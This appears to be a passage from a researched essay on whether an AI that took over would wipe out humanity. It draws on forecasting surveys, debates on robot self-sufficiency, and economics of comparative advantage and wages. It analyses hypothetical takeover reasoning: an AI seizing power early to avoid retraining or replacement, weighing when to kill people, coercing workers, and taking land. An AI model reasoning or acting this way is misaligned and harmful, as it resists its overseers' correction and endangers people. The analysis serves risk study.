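| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Nuclear war, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
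| Engineered disease, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |

Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to cause a catastrophe than an extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only about a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. They seem to have thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in near-extinction. These ratios are rough, because each one divides the median of one set of answers by the median of another. The figures for engineered disease come from a separate survey after the tournament.

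The forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction often pointed to people in remote places. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to groups with no contact with the wider world. Another team argued that an AI attacking humanity would have reason to target the people who could compete with it, but no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons.

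This is a good reply to the argument from security, at least in the short run. Most people alive today could not build a rival AI, so an AI that killed only potential builders would cause mass death but not extinction. The villagers' descendants might learn to build a rival in a few centuries, but by then the AI would be able to guard them using almost none of its resources. The reply is much weaker if the danger is industrial growth, because an AI with no interest in the people of the Sahara might still cover the desert with solar panels.

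These forecasts are now four years old, and the participants made them just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the predictions that had come due. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the progress that happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups had expected AI to take longer than it did to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had put the chance of success by 2025 at 2.3%. Across all the questions that had come due, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear connection with how likely they thought extinction was. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore little reason to trust them more on extinction.

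Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The experts were also an unusual group. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quoted the finding that 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to AI risk. Another pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the wording had affected the tournament's participants less, since experts already had views and superforecasters were used to probabilities.

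The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a separate study of 22 people, found an even wider disagreement. Participants who were worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. These figures are not forecasts of extinction, because an existential catastrophe can include permanently ruining humanity's prospects while leaving people alive. Small polls since then have not settled how likely extinction is. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, which only helps explain what they mean by the word.

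### Would nature continue?

Nature would probably recover from a nuclear war that wiped out humans. The soot would settle, the radiation would fade, and forests would grow back over the fields. Life recovered from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and Vermeer's team thought that even a nuclear attack on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid did. A disease that infected only people would do most other species no direct harm, and many would gain from the end of farming, hunting and fishing. Species that depend on humans, such as cattle, lapdogs and head lice, would do badly.

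After killing all humans, an AI could go on using land, sunlight and minerals, and it would be much better at getting them than any plant or animal. Nature could grow back over the ruins of human cities only if the AI stopped expanding. Even if the AI's power use doubled only once a decade, waste heat would make the Earth's surface uninhabitable for animals in about 130 years. A cleared rainforest can take longer than that to recover its former mix of species.

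In a 2024 online exchange, one writer estimated a less than 0.1% chance that nature would survive if an AI wiped out every human. He argued that an AI with almost any goal would want the atoms and energy that living things depend on. Most of a planet's matter lies far below its surface, so the AI might eventually take the whole Earth apart to build structures in space. Humans have driven many species extinct by hunting them or taking their habitat, and the AI could do the same to every remaining species.

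A critic thought this was plausible but much too confident. Many people value conservation, and an AI that was only somewhat misaligned might end up with some version of that value, particularly as it could be a fairly simple goal. Preserving one planet would take only a tiny fraction of the resources the AI could expect to gain. The critic largely accepted the objection that such an AI would probably spare some humans too, but suggested that an AI might be too weak to take over reliably without killing everyone, and then leave nature alone because forests and animals were much less of a threat.

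The critic put the chance of nature surviving total human extinction at around 1%, partly to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning. If most humans died but the AI kept a few, he put it in the tens of percent. The higher figure makes sense because an AI that keeps some people has shown that it does not destroy everything it can, and because those people might use whatever resources they have to protect other species.

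Whether other species would die out too depends mainly on why the AI killed people. If it killed them for their land or as a side effect of its growth, other species would probably follow. If it killed them for security, it would have no security reason to destroy a coral reef, but the reef would survive only if the AI stopped expanding before destroying it for some other reason. Suppose that a quarter of human extinctions are killings for security, and that in one in twenty of those the AI stops growing while most species are still alive. Nature then survives in about 1.25% of human extinctions. For that figure to fall below 0.1%, the AI would have to stop in time in fewer than one in 250 of the killings for security. These numbers are invented, but they show how confident someone defending an estimate below 0.1% would have to be that the AI would keep expanding.

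The estimates also depend on what counts as nature. Bacteria in deep rock could survive the loss of every forest and fish, so someone who counts them as nature should give nature much better odds of survival than someone thinking of rainforests.

Whether other species outlasted humans would also depend on how the AI killed people. If it heated the planet until people could no longer live even at the poles, for example, elephants would die out long before the last people did.

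## How long an AI would depend on human workers

An AI that killed everyone today would lose the people who keep it running. To survive without them, it would need a self-sufficient AI population. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines this as a population that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Her definition includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and repair it all.

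### Who keeps the machines running

An AI runs on chips in a data centre and needs a constant supply of electricity. Crews at power stations handle the fuel, watch the boilers or reactors and replace worn parts. Line workers repair the grid after storms, and technicians in the data centres swap failed chips and fix leaking pipes. This work is only enough to keep an AI at its present size, and it can continue only until the spare parts run out.

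Making new chips takes a much longer chain of work. As Cotra describes it, the AIs would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. Today people do much of this work, and they drive the trucks and crew the ships that carry materials from one stage to the next. The *2025 Annual Report* of ASML, which makes lithography machines, gives some idea of the labour behind a single stage. In 2025 ASML sold 535 systems, had more than 44,000 employees (about 82 for each system) and bought from 5,100 suppliers with workers of their own. ASML reports that its support engineers already use AI to diagnose faults in machines at customers' plants, but the company still sends an engineer.

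### The work behind one transformer

Every data centre gets its power through transformers, which raise the voltage so electricity can travel long distances and lower it again at the other end. The largest are the size of a building and weigh up to 450 tonnes, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) describes how a factory makes a transformer. Engineers design each one to order. Highly trained workers build the core from thin sheets of a special magnetic steel, which only a few mills in the world can make at the quality required. A fairly large unit needs 77 to 100 tonnes of it. Other workers wind insulated copper into coils, using nine miles (14 kilometres) or more for each transformer, according to WYSO's *The crafters powering the AI boom* (2026).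 The factory then dries the core and coils, because moisture weakens the insulation, and seals them in a steel tank. A little dust at this stage can spoil the transformer.

The finished transformer is too heavy for an ordinary railway wagon, so workers partly disassemble it and load it onto a special one. North America had only about thirty of these wagons in 2014. If the transformer goes by road, officials may first have to inspect the bridges, and crews move overhead wires and lamp posts out of the way.

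A buyer now waits two and a half to three years for a large transformer, and up to five for the highest voltages, according to CleanTechnica's *US Hydropower Faces Supply Chain Challenges with Large Power Transformers* (2026). Most of that time is probably spent in a queue, since American factories delivered in five to twelve months in 2010, when demand was lower. An AI that controlled the order books could skip the queue, but adding factories would be harder. An executive at Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, told pv magazine in *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the specialised machines for a new factory take two to four years to arrive, and that training engineers also slows expansion. His company is enlarging its plant in Virginia, which employs about 850 people, and Electrek's *The US's largest transformer factory is coming for the AI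 power boom* reports that the $457 million project will add around 825 jobs. A company with such a backlog would have good reason to buy robots instead if they could do the work at a reasonable price.

An AI could, however, run on existing equipment for a while. Large transformers can last for decades, and the average one in the United States was about 40 years old in 2014. WYSO reports that data centres could soon use 12% of the country's electricity, so if everyone died, most of the grid's transformers would become spares. Chips wear out faster. If a tenth of them failed each year, half would be gone in less than seven years. But as Cotra points out, AIs could make their own code more efficient and fit more copies onto the same hardware. An AI with a short project might need no new chips, although it would still need something that could physically refuel the power station.

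### Ten years or fifty

Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about how long this dependence will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published by the magazine Asterisk, she said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee thought there was less than a 10% chance it would arrive within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

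Lee thinks an AI would need humanoid robots to be self-sufficient, and that the world is nowhere near having the right ones. Once there is a working prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to build a fleet of between 100 million and a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He compares them with the wheeled robots that the company Starship uses to deliver lunches, which seemed to work well when he saw them at a university. Six years later they still weren't everywhere, although they needed no great technical breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects it to take years more before most taxis are driverless.

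Cotra replied that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. The robots aren't very useful yet, but she suspects their "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and the growth in production that Lee is waiting for may have already begun. She asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if output of robots as capable as human bodies were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts. Annual doubling would raise output from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million in about 13 years and a billion in about 17, which falls within his range. They therefore disagree more about when the growth starts than about how it proceeds afterward.

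Lee doubts that today's robot bodies are good enough to replace human workers. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. A person's body also heals and can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week may cost more in repairs than it earns. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if somebody redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

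Some of the delays in Lee's examples would not apply to an AI that controlled the Earth, because it would not need to make a profit, as Starship does, or get permission from regulators, as Waymo does. Robots would still break down and factories would still take time to build, but his estimate of 10 to 20 years is more persuasive as a forecast for the present economy than for an AI that could use most of the world's factories to build robots.

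Knowledge that nobody has written down could make an AI depend on human workers for even longer. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know details such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answered that companies will have trained AIs on the most valuable of these workers' tasks, because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

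They also disagreed about how many people a mostly automated industry would need. Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee agreed. Cotra thought the number could fall to thousands while millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thought it would stay much higher because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

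### How quickly robots could build more robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the automation of industry into three stages. In the first, human workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them what to do next. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots can build everything needed for more such factories. In the third, very small machines build things, and they copy themselves faster because they are small.

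They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers by a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs, then round down from twelve. Manual work would become more valuable for a time, because machines would have taken over the thinking. But the cameras would also record how workers do their jobs, including some of the unwritten knowledge that Lee described, so the workers would help train their replacements.

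For the second stage, they tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. One of their two methods starts from American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all that output were new factories and machines, it would match the existing stock in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

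The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and take time to build, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would remove much of the labour cost. Elsewhere in the same note they say "a few years", which fits the precedents better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years, and the world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years to double. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* suggests much faster doubling. It claims that factories can usually double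 physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that growth is slower today because the number of human workers grows so slowly.

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, and their number should then grow faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their cost halved. Halving the cost would also halve the doubling time. Suppose the world starts with 100,000 robots and a doubling time of one year. The table shows how soon the number would reach 100 million, the low end of Lee's range for the fleet, and 100 trillion, roughly where Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth would run out of energy for them.

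| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years to 100 million robots | Years to 100 trillion robots | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | under a second |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6 | about 9 hours |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | about 6 days |

The shortest doubling times are physically implausible. Davidson and Hadshar put the practical limit at days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. That limit has less effect on the years in the table, because the first few doublings take about half the time. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, every figure would be twice as large. Running 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each would require about nine doublings of today's power use, more than today's solar panels could supply even if they covered all the world's land.

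One reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* complained that it ignores Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. Robots might build a transformer factory in a month and then wait two years for one of its specialised machines. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one slow kind of equipment could hold back all the rest. They doubt that raw materials would do so for long, since human bodies consist mostly of common elements and past economies found substitutes for scarce resources. The objection is strongest for the early doublings, when robots would still be using today's machines to make new ones. Since those doublings take up most of the time, even a temporary bottleneck could add years to the period in which an AI needed people.

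Cotra can imagine an AI skipping the robots by having people do laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines. Lee thought a very intelligent AI would probably find a method like this eventually, but that it could take decades.

### Whom dependence protects

As long as an AI needs even one kind of human worker, it has a strong reason not to kill everyone. That reason lasts until machines can do the work efficiently.

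This dependence protects only the workers and the people who support them. Suppose 50 million people keep the AI running, and each needs three others to provide food, housing and medical care. That makes 200 million people, or 2.5% of humanity. The AI might spare many more out of caution, since it couldn't easily tell in advance who had skills it would need, such as restarting an old pump, and its workers might refuse to work if it killed their families. It would also need to keep more people if the dependence lasted a long time. Most of today's workers could do the job for ten years, but over fifty years the AI would need children to be born, grow up and learn the trades.

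The protection that comes from an AI's need for human workers would also weaken long before it ended. If an AI needed tens of millions of workers across the world, enough of them could disable it by stopping work together. If it needed only a few hundred, as Cotra warned, it could rely on people whom it had coerced or who were willing to help. It would have to keep those few hundred fed, but everyone else would have lost their bargaining power.

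Feeding the workers would also give the AI a reason to keep some crops and perhaps some livestock, but not wild animals such as tigers. Wild species would benefit from the AI's dependence on workers mainly because it would slow industrial growth. If directing human workers raises output only about tenfold, and power use rises in proportion, industry would double little more than three times before robots took over, and most species could survive that much growth.

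### Why a threatened AI might not wait

A patient AI could take control, keep people at work and build robots until it no longer needed anyone. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly rule the world firmly while still relying on people for important physical tasks. If the AI expected to stay in control, it would be sensible to wait a few years for a much better chance of surviving without people.

Suppose a misaligned AI needs ten more years to become self-sufficient, and has a 30% chance of keeping its industry going if it kills everyone now. If its risk of losing power to humans or a rival AI is 1% a year, it has about a 90% chance of keeping power for the ten years, so it should wait. If the risk is 20% a year, that chance falls to 11%, and killing everyone now looks better. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an AI's dependence on human workers protects people less when the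 AI is likely to lose power soon.

Before a takeover, an AI might face risks of this size every year, because its makers could retrain it or replace it with a newer system. That would be a reason to seize power early, even if it still needed people, but rarely a reason to kill them early, because once in power it could confiscate computers instead and leave the workers in their jobs. Killing people early makes more sense for an AI that could finish what it wanted to do before the electricity failed, or one that didn't mind being destroyed.

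Whether an AI would keep people alive for their labor depends on whether it believes it needs them. An AI that wrongly thought it needed people would keep them alive, while one that wrongly thought it could manage without them might kill everyone, then break down when nobody could repair a chip plant. The breakdown would come too late to help humans, but many other species would outlive both humans and the AI.

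### Needing people and trading with them

An AI might need people, or it might only gain by trading with them. It needs them if killing them would deprive it of something it cannot replace. It gains by trade if it could do everything itself but does better by leaving some of the work to people and giving them something in return. For example, a hospital needs its only surgeon because it cannot perform surgery without her. The surgeon could do her own typing, but she has more time for patients if someone else does it.

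According to the supply-chain arguments, an AI would need human workers because one missing skill could stop a whole industry. These arguments can be very strong, but only until machines acquire that skill. An argument from trade doesn't require any human skill to be irreplaceable, so it could still apply after machines had become better than people at every task. But the AI would gain at most what it saved by using a person instead of a machine.

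An AI might also keep some people as a backup, because they could eventually build new machines if all the existing ones failed. But the new machines might have different goals, so an AI that wanted its own goals to survive would do better to store copies of itself in several safe places.

People would not necessarily live well just because an AI needed their work or traded with them. An AI that needed miners could force them to work, as slaveholders have done throughout history. Trade usually benefits both sides because neither can take what the other has, but a dominant AI could. Once it no longer needed human workers, their survival would depend on whether their work was worth more than the land and energy used to feed them and keep them alive.

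## Whether cheap human labour would be worth its keep

Even if machines could do every job better than any person, an AI that owned them might still gain by giving people work, because a machine doing one job is not free to do another. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why countries trade. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other output than it would for anyone else. Someone who is worse than a machine at every task still has a comparative advantage in one, unless the machine's lead is exactly the same in all of them.

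### Pumps and circuit boards

Suppose an AI has ten machines. In a day, each machine can inspect 100 pumps or make 1,000 circuit boards, while a person can inspect 10 pumps or make 10 boards. The AI needs 100 inspections a day, so without the person it uses one machine for inspections and gets 9,000 boards from the other nine. If the person does ten of the inspections, that machine is free for a tenth of the day and can make 100 extra boards, whereas the person could make only 10 boards directly. Output rises even though each machine is ten times faster than the person at inspecting pumps.

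A person working alone would have 10 boards at the end of the day. If the AI pays that person more than 10 but fewer than 100 boards for the ten inspections, both do better than they would apart.

But keeping a person alive and able to work also takes resources, and the value of those resources is the subsistence cost. Suppose a board is worth 1 at first and the subsistence cost is 50 a day. While the AI has only ten machines, it can spend 50 on the person and get 100 in return. Then it learns to build and run more machines for 200 a day each. It keeps adding them until boards are so plentiful that another 1,000 are worth only 200.

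| Value per day | Only ten machines | Machines plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| One machine's work | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ten inspections by a person | 100 | 20 |
| Ten boards made by a person | 10 | 2 |
| Subsistence cost | 50 | 50 |

When machines are plentiful, the person is still more useful inspecting pumps than making boards, and ten human inspections still free a machine to make 100 more boards. But the AI would now pay at most 20 for those inspections, and nobody can live on 20. If it spent the 50 it costs to keep the person on a quarter of another machine instead, it would get 25 inspections rather than 10.

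The AI therefore gains by feeding a worker only if

*C* / *m* > *K*,

where *C* is the value of a machine's day, *m* is how many times better the machine is at the worker's best task, and *K* is the subsistence cost. The left side is the most the AI would pay. Comparative advantage determines which task the person should do, but it does not guarantee that the task pays enough to live on.

### If chips stay scarce

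The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, since republished with clarifications) that *C* could stay high. AI runs on computing power, or compute, which human brains and muscles do not use. Compute is finite, however much of it the world has, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the compute the AI doctor uses could produce $2,000 if it did electrical engineering instead. Using it for medicine would lose $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

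This works only if more compute is hard to get. The AI doctor is five times as good as the human doctor, so a fifth of its compute would replace her. If all of its compute is worth $2,000, a fifth is worth $400, and she is well worth employing. If new chip factories brought the value down to $100, a fifth would be worth $20, and nobody would pay her more than that.

Smith replies that comparative advantage still matters however abundant AI becomes. He argues that more AI makes society richer, a richer society demands more from AI, and so the opportunity cost of using it for minor jobs keeps rising. He also cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that chip production has its own bottlenecks.

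Smith claims only that well-paid human work is possible, however, and he acknowledges that competition with AI for energy could prevent it. If an AI's owners could turn energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting its use of energy and land. He also assumes that humans own the AI. A takeover would remove both protections, because nobody could tax a dominant agent or restrict its data centres.

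### Uneven abilities

In *What about the horses* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that *m* will stay low for some tasks. He says that an AI is a perfect substitute for human workers only if its lead is the same in every task. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, and people can specialise in economics. Labour economists find that even human graduates are far from perfect substitutes for workers without degrees, and AI differs from people much more than people differ from one another.

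Tabarrok concedes that this does not guarantee good wages. More AI would raise how much each person produces, but it might also make those products so abundant that their price fell by more than output rose. He instead expects wages to stay up because better technology and equipment make workers more productive, and because people who own AI will spend part of their new wealth on things that other people make.

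The pump example already includes uneven abilities, with the machine 100 times better than the person at making boards but only ten times better at inspecting pumps. That difference gave the person a job, but the job did not pay enough for their food. If machines are plentiful at 200 a day and a person's subsistence costs 50, the person is worth keeping only if there is useful work at which the machine is less than four times as good. One commenter on Tabarrok's post compared this to buying an engine with 100 times a horse's power and ten times its torque. A buyer who wants either power or torque would still choose the engine.

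Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* that predictions of human obsolescence rest entirely on the assumption that AI will eventually be a perfect substitute for people. That is a good objection to forecasts about the next few years. But AI can make people unprofitable without being a perfect substitute, if it is cheap enough at each individual task.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any suitable task would remain for humans. In "Will AI find us useful to keep around?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed from one another more than people do.

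In their examples, people work with a machine on the same task, while comparative advantage would give the person a separate one, so the AI wouldn't have to consult the pump inspector about circuit boards. But it would still have to give instructions, wait for slow answers and check the work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that these transaction costs could outweigh the gains. If the inspector's work is worth 20 a day and supervision costs 15, the AI gains only 5. If supervision costs more than 20, the AI loses by using the inspector.

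### What a wage would settle at

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what happens to wages when AI can do all useful work and compute keeps growing. According to Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a person's wage settles at the value of the compute needed to do the same work:

*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

Here *s* is a type of skill and *W*(*s*) is the wage a person with that skill earns. *A* is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of compute. CEU(*s*), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace that person in the task where replacing them takes the most compute. In the pump example, the inspector was worth a tenth of a machine's day, so CEU is a tenth and *A* is the value of the machine's whole day.

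The formula applies directly to people who work alongside AI at the same kind of task. AI may also leave people what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as crafts or live performance, which the economy can grow without. These jobs would pay less than the formula gives, because at higher wages it would make sense to use compute instead.

The model also helps to settle Smith's claim about opportunity cost. As compute grows, *A* falls and levels off above zero, so human work never becomes worthless, but its value doesn't rise without limit either. Restrepo then adds scientific work done by AI, which makes everything more productive. His output formula for that version implies that wages would rise with technology.

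Even then, people would earn a tiny share of the economy's income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that the world's computers together can do about 10²¹. By this measure, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. But he also cites an estimate that total compute could reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. Human labour would then earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income. That could still be enough to live on. The wage could fall much further if AI learned to do a job with far less computation than a brain performs, because the value of human work in compute depends on how much the software needs to do the same job.

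Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. Some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they do today, so an efficient economy must get at least that much value from their labour. He says this argument fails if production also needs a scarce resource, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it. But he thinks the loss to workers would be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. The argument fails completely if a dominant agent stops anyone from setting up the zone.

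### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett starts from the scarce resources. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which the AI research organisation published in January 2025, he uses a standard model in which output depends on technology *T*, labour *L* and capital *K*ₑ, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment:

output = *T* × *L*^*a* × *K*ₑ^*b*.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

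wage = *a* × *T* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*ₑ^*b*.

Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as *L* grows. If AI can replace any worker, each new AI adds to *L*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and the number of workers, human and artificial, grows a hundredfold while equipment stays the same. The wage falls to about 16% of its old level, because there is too little equipment for so many workers.

AIs can also build tools, which brings wages back up, but nobody can make more land. In a version of the model with land, the exponents for labour, capital and land add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both labour and capital grow a millionfold on the same land, the wage falls to a quarter of its old level. Technology would have to improve fourfold to keep the wage from falling.

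Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages stable or rising for many years after AI can do every job. He does not expect this to last, because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After innovation slows down, wages would fall towards the cost of sustaining the cheapest kind of worker. For most of history, that was the cost of food for a human. Barnett argues that it would become the cost of electricity for an AI, which could be less than the cost of a human's food.

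Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. His guesses allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. After a takeover, those laws would be gone, and the AI might not care who did the work. The risk that human workers would produce too little to cover their upkeep would therefore be higher than his guesses imply.

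### The cost of one person

A commenter on Tabarrok's post wrote that people have a biological minimum wage of about 100 watts, the rate at which a body uses energy. That is about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. An AI would need little energy to sustain a worker if it could supply that energy directly, but food comes from fields, which are very inefficient at collecting sunlight.

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for eight billion people, or 0.2 hectares each. Solar panels delivering 40 watts per square metre would supply 80 kilowatts from that area, 800 times the power a human body uses. Panels a quarter as productive would still supply 20 kilowatts. The 0.2 hectares somewhat overstates the land needed to feed a person, because part of the world's cropland produces animal feed, fuel and fibre, and a person could live on less. Covering all the cropland with the better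 panels would provide roughly 32 times the world's present power use, enough for five of the doublings that an expanding AI might want.

Suppose a robot and the chips that control it use 2 kilowatts. A person's plot could power 40 such robots. A robot that works as fast as a person would need 4,000 kilowatt-hours to do what the person does in a 2,000-hour working year, and the plot could supply about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Once land for power is the main constraint, even a robot a hundred times slower than a person would be a better use of the land, because it would need less of it to do the same work.

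Robots currently cost more than human workers kept at the poverty line. Davidson and Hadshar assumed a price of $100,000 per robot. If a robot lasts five years and needs $10,000 a year for repairs and power, it costs $30,000 a year. Working 8,000 hours a year, it does the work of four people, so replacing each person costs $7,500 a year. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Keeping a worker and one dependent child or elderly relative at that level costs about $2,200 a year. An AI that chose by these costs would keep the person, even if the robot could do every task as well.

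The robot becomes cheaper in either of two ways:

- The cost of robots halves twice, to just under $1,900 for a person's annual work. On Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, this would take between two and ten doublings in the number of robots.
- Land becomes scarce. The worker and the relative need 0.4 hectares, which could produce 1.4 million kilowatt-hours a year. If each one is worth just 0.4 cents more than it costs to generate, the land is worth over $5,300 a year as a solar farm, and feeding two people from it costs more than using the robot.

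Better farming would reduce the land needed to feed each person. One commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggested that indoor farms run by robots could grow more than ten times as much food on the same area. With a tenfold increase, each person's plot would shrink to 0.02 hectares. Solar panels on that plot could still power four robots, not counting the electricity the indoor farm would use.

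Raising new workers costs even more than keeping existing ones. Another reader of Tabarrok's post estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a human worker, but 20 minutes to start another copy of an AI. A childhood at bare subsistence would cost far less than $300,000, but it would still take years. An AI can therefore have a good economic reason to keep existing adults but no reason to want them to have children.

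### Why an AI that could take everything need not trade

In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each, the total is 390 hours. If England makes two units of cloth and Portugal two of wine, the total falls to 360, and trade lets the countries share the 30 hours saved.

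But England and Portugal share the savings only because either country could refuse to trade and look after itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines a version of Ricardo's example in which the dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still do best to have the Portuguese make wine, since that saves the same 30 hours, but he could keep all the benefit, because a Portuguese worker who refused would face death instead of being free to look after himself.

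Another example shows how little trade can be worth to the stronger side. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it with the AI for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI takes the person's 10,000 joules instead, it can make 500 videos with them.

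A dominant agent could take land without buying it or winning over its owners, so it would hire people only if their labour was worth more to it than the resources they lived on. Some European colonists grew rich by trading with Native Americans, but colonists often gained more by taking the land. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches the Earth to $77 out of a billionaire's $170 billion. He thinks it would be odd if people could use that sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could. Even if they could, it could probably force them to do so.

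A more hopeful view of what happens after wages collapse also depends on secure property. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) accepts that full automation could push wages below subsistence but expects most people to be much better off, because they can live on investments. A retired person with shares in a robot factory, for example, does not need a job. This prediction could hold where courts enforce ownership, but once an AI controls the factory, the courts and the police, shareholders get only what it chooses to pay them.

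### Would we trade with ants?

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore human labour often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in a post for the research group AI Impacts, replies that ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, carrying glue into cracks or keeping other insects off crops. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400.

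Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs about $3, but she raises their daily wage to $5 because they might otherwise prefer to forage. If a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects about 50 grams of crumbs a day. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

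We can't make the deal, she argues, because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return, and they may not have the memory or the concepts to keep their side of an agreement. An AI could talk to people, though, and even a simple bargain could save lives. For example, it could offer to leave people alone if they moved off a site it wanted.

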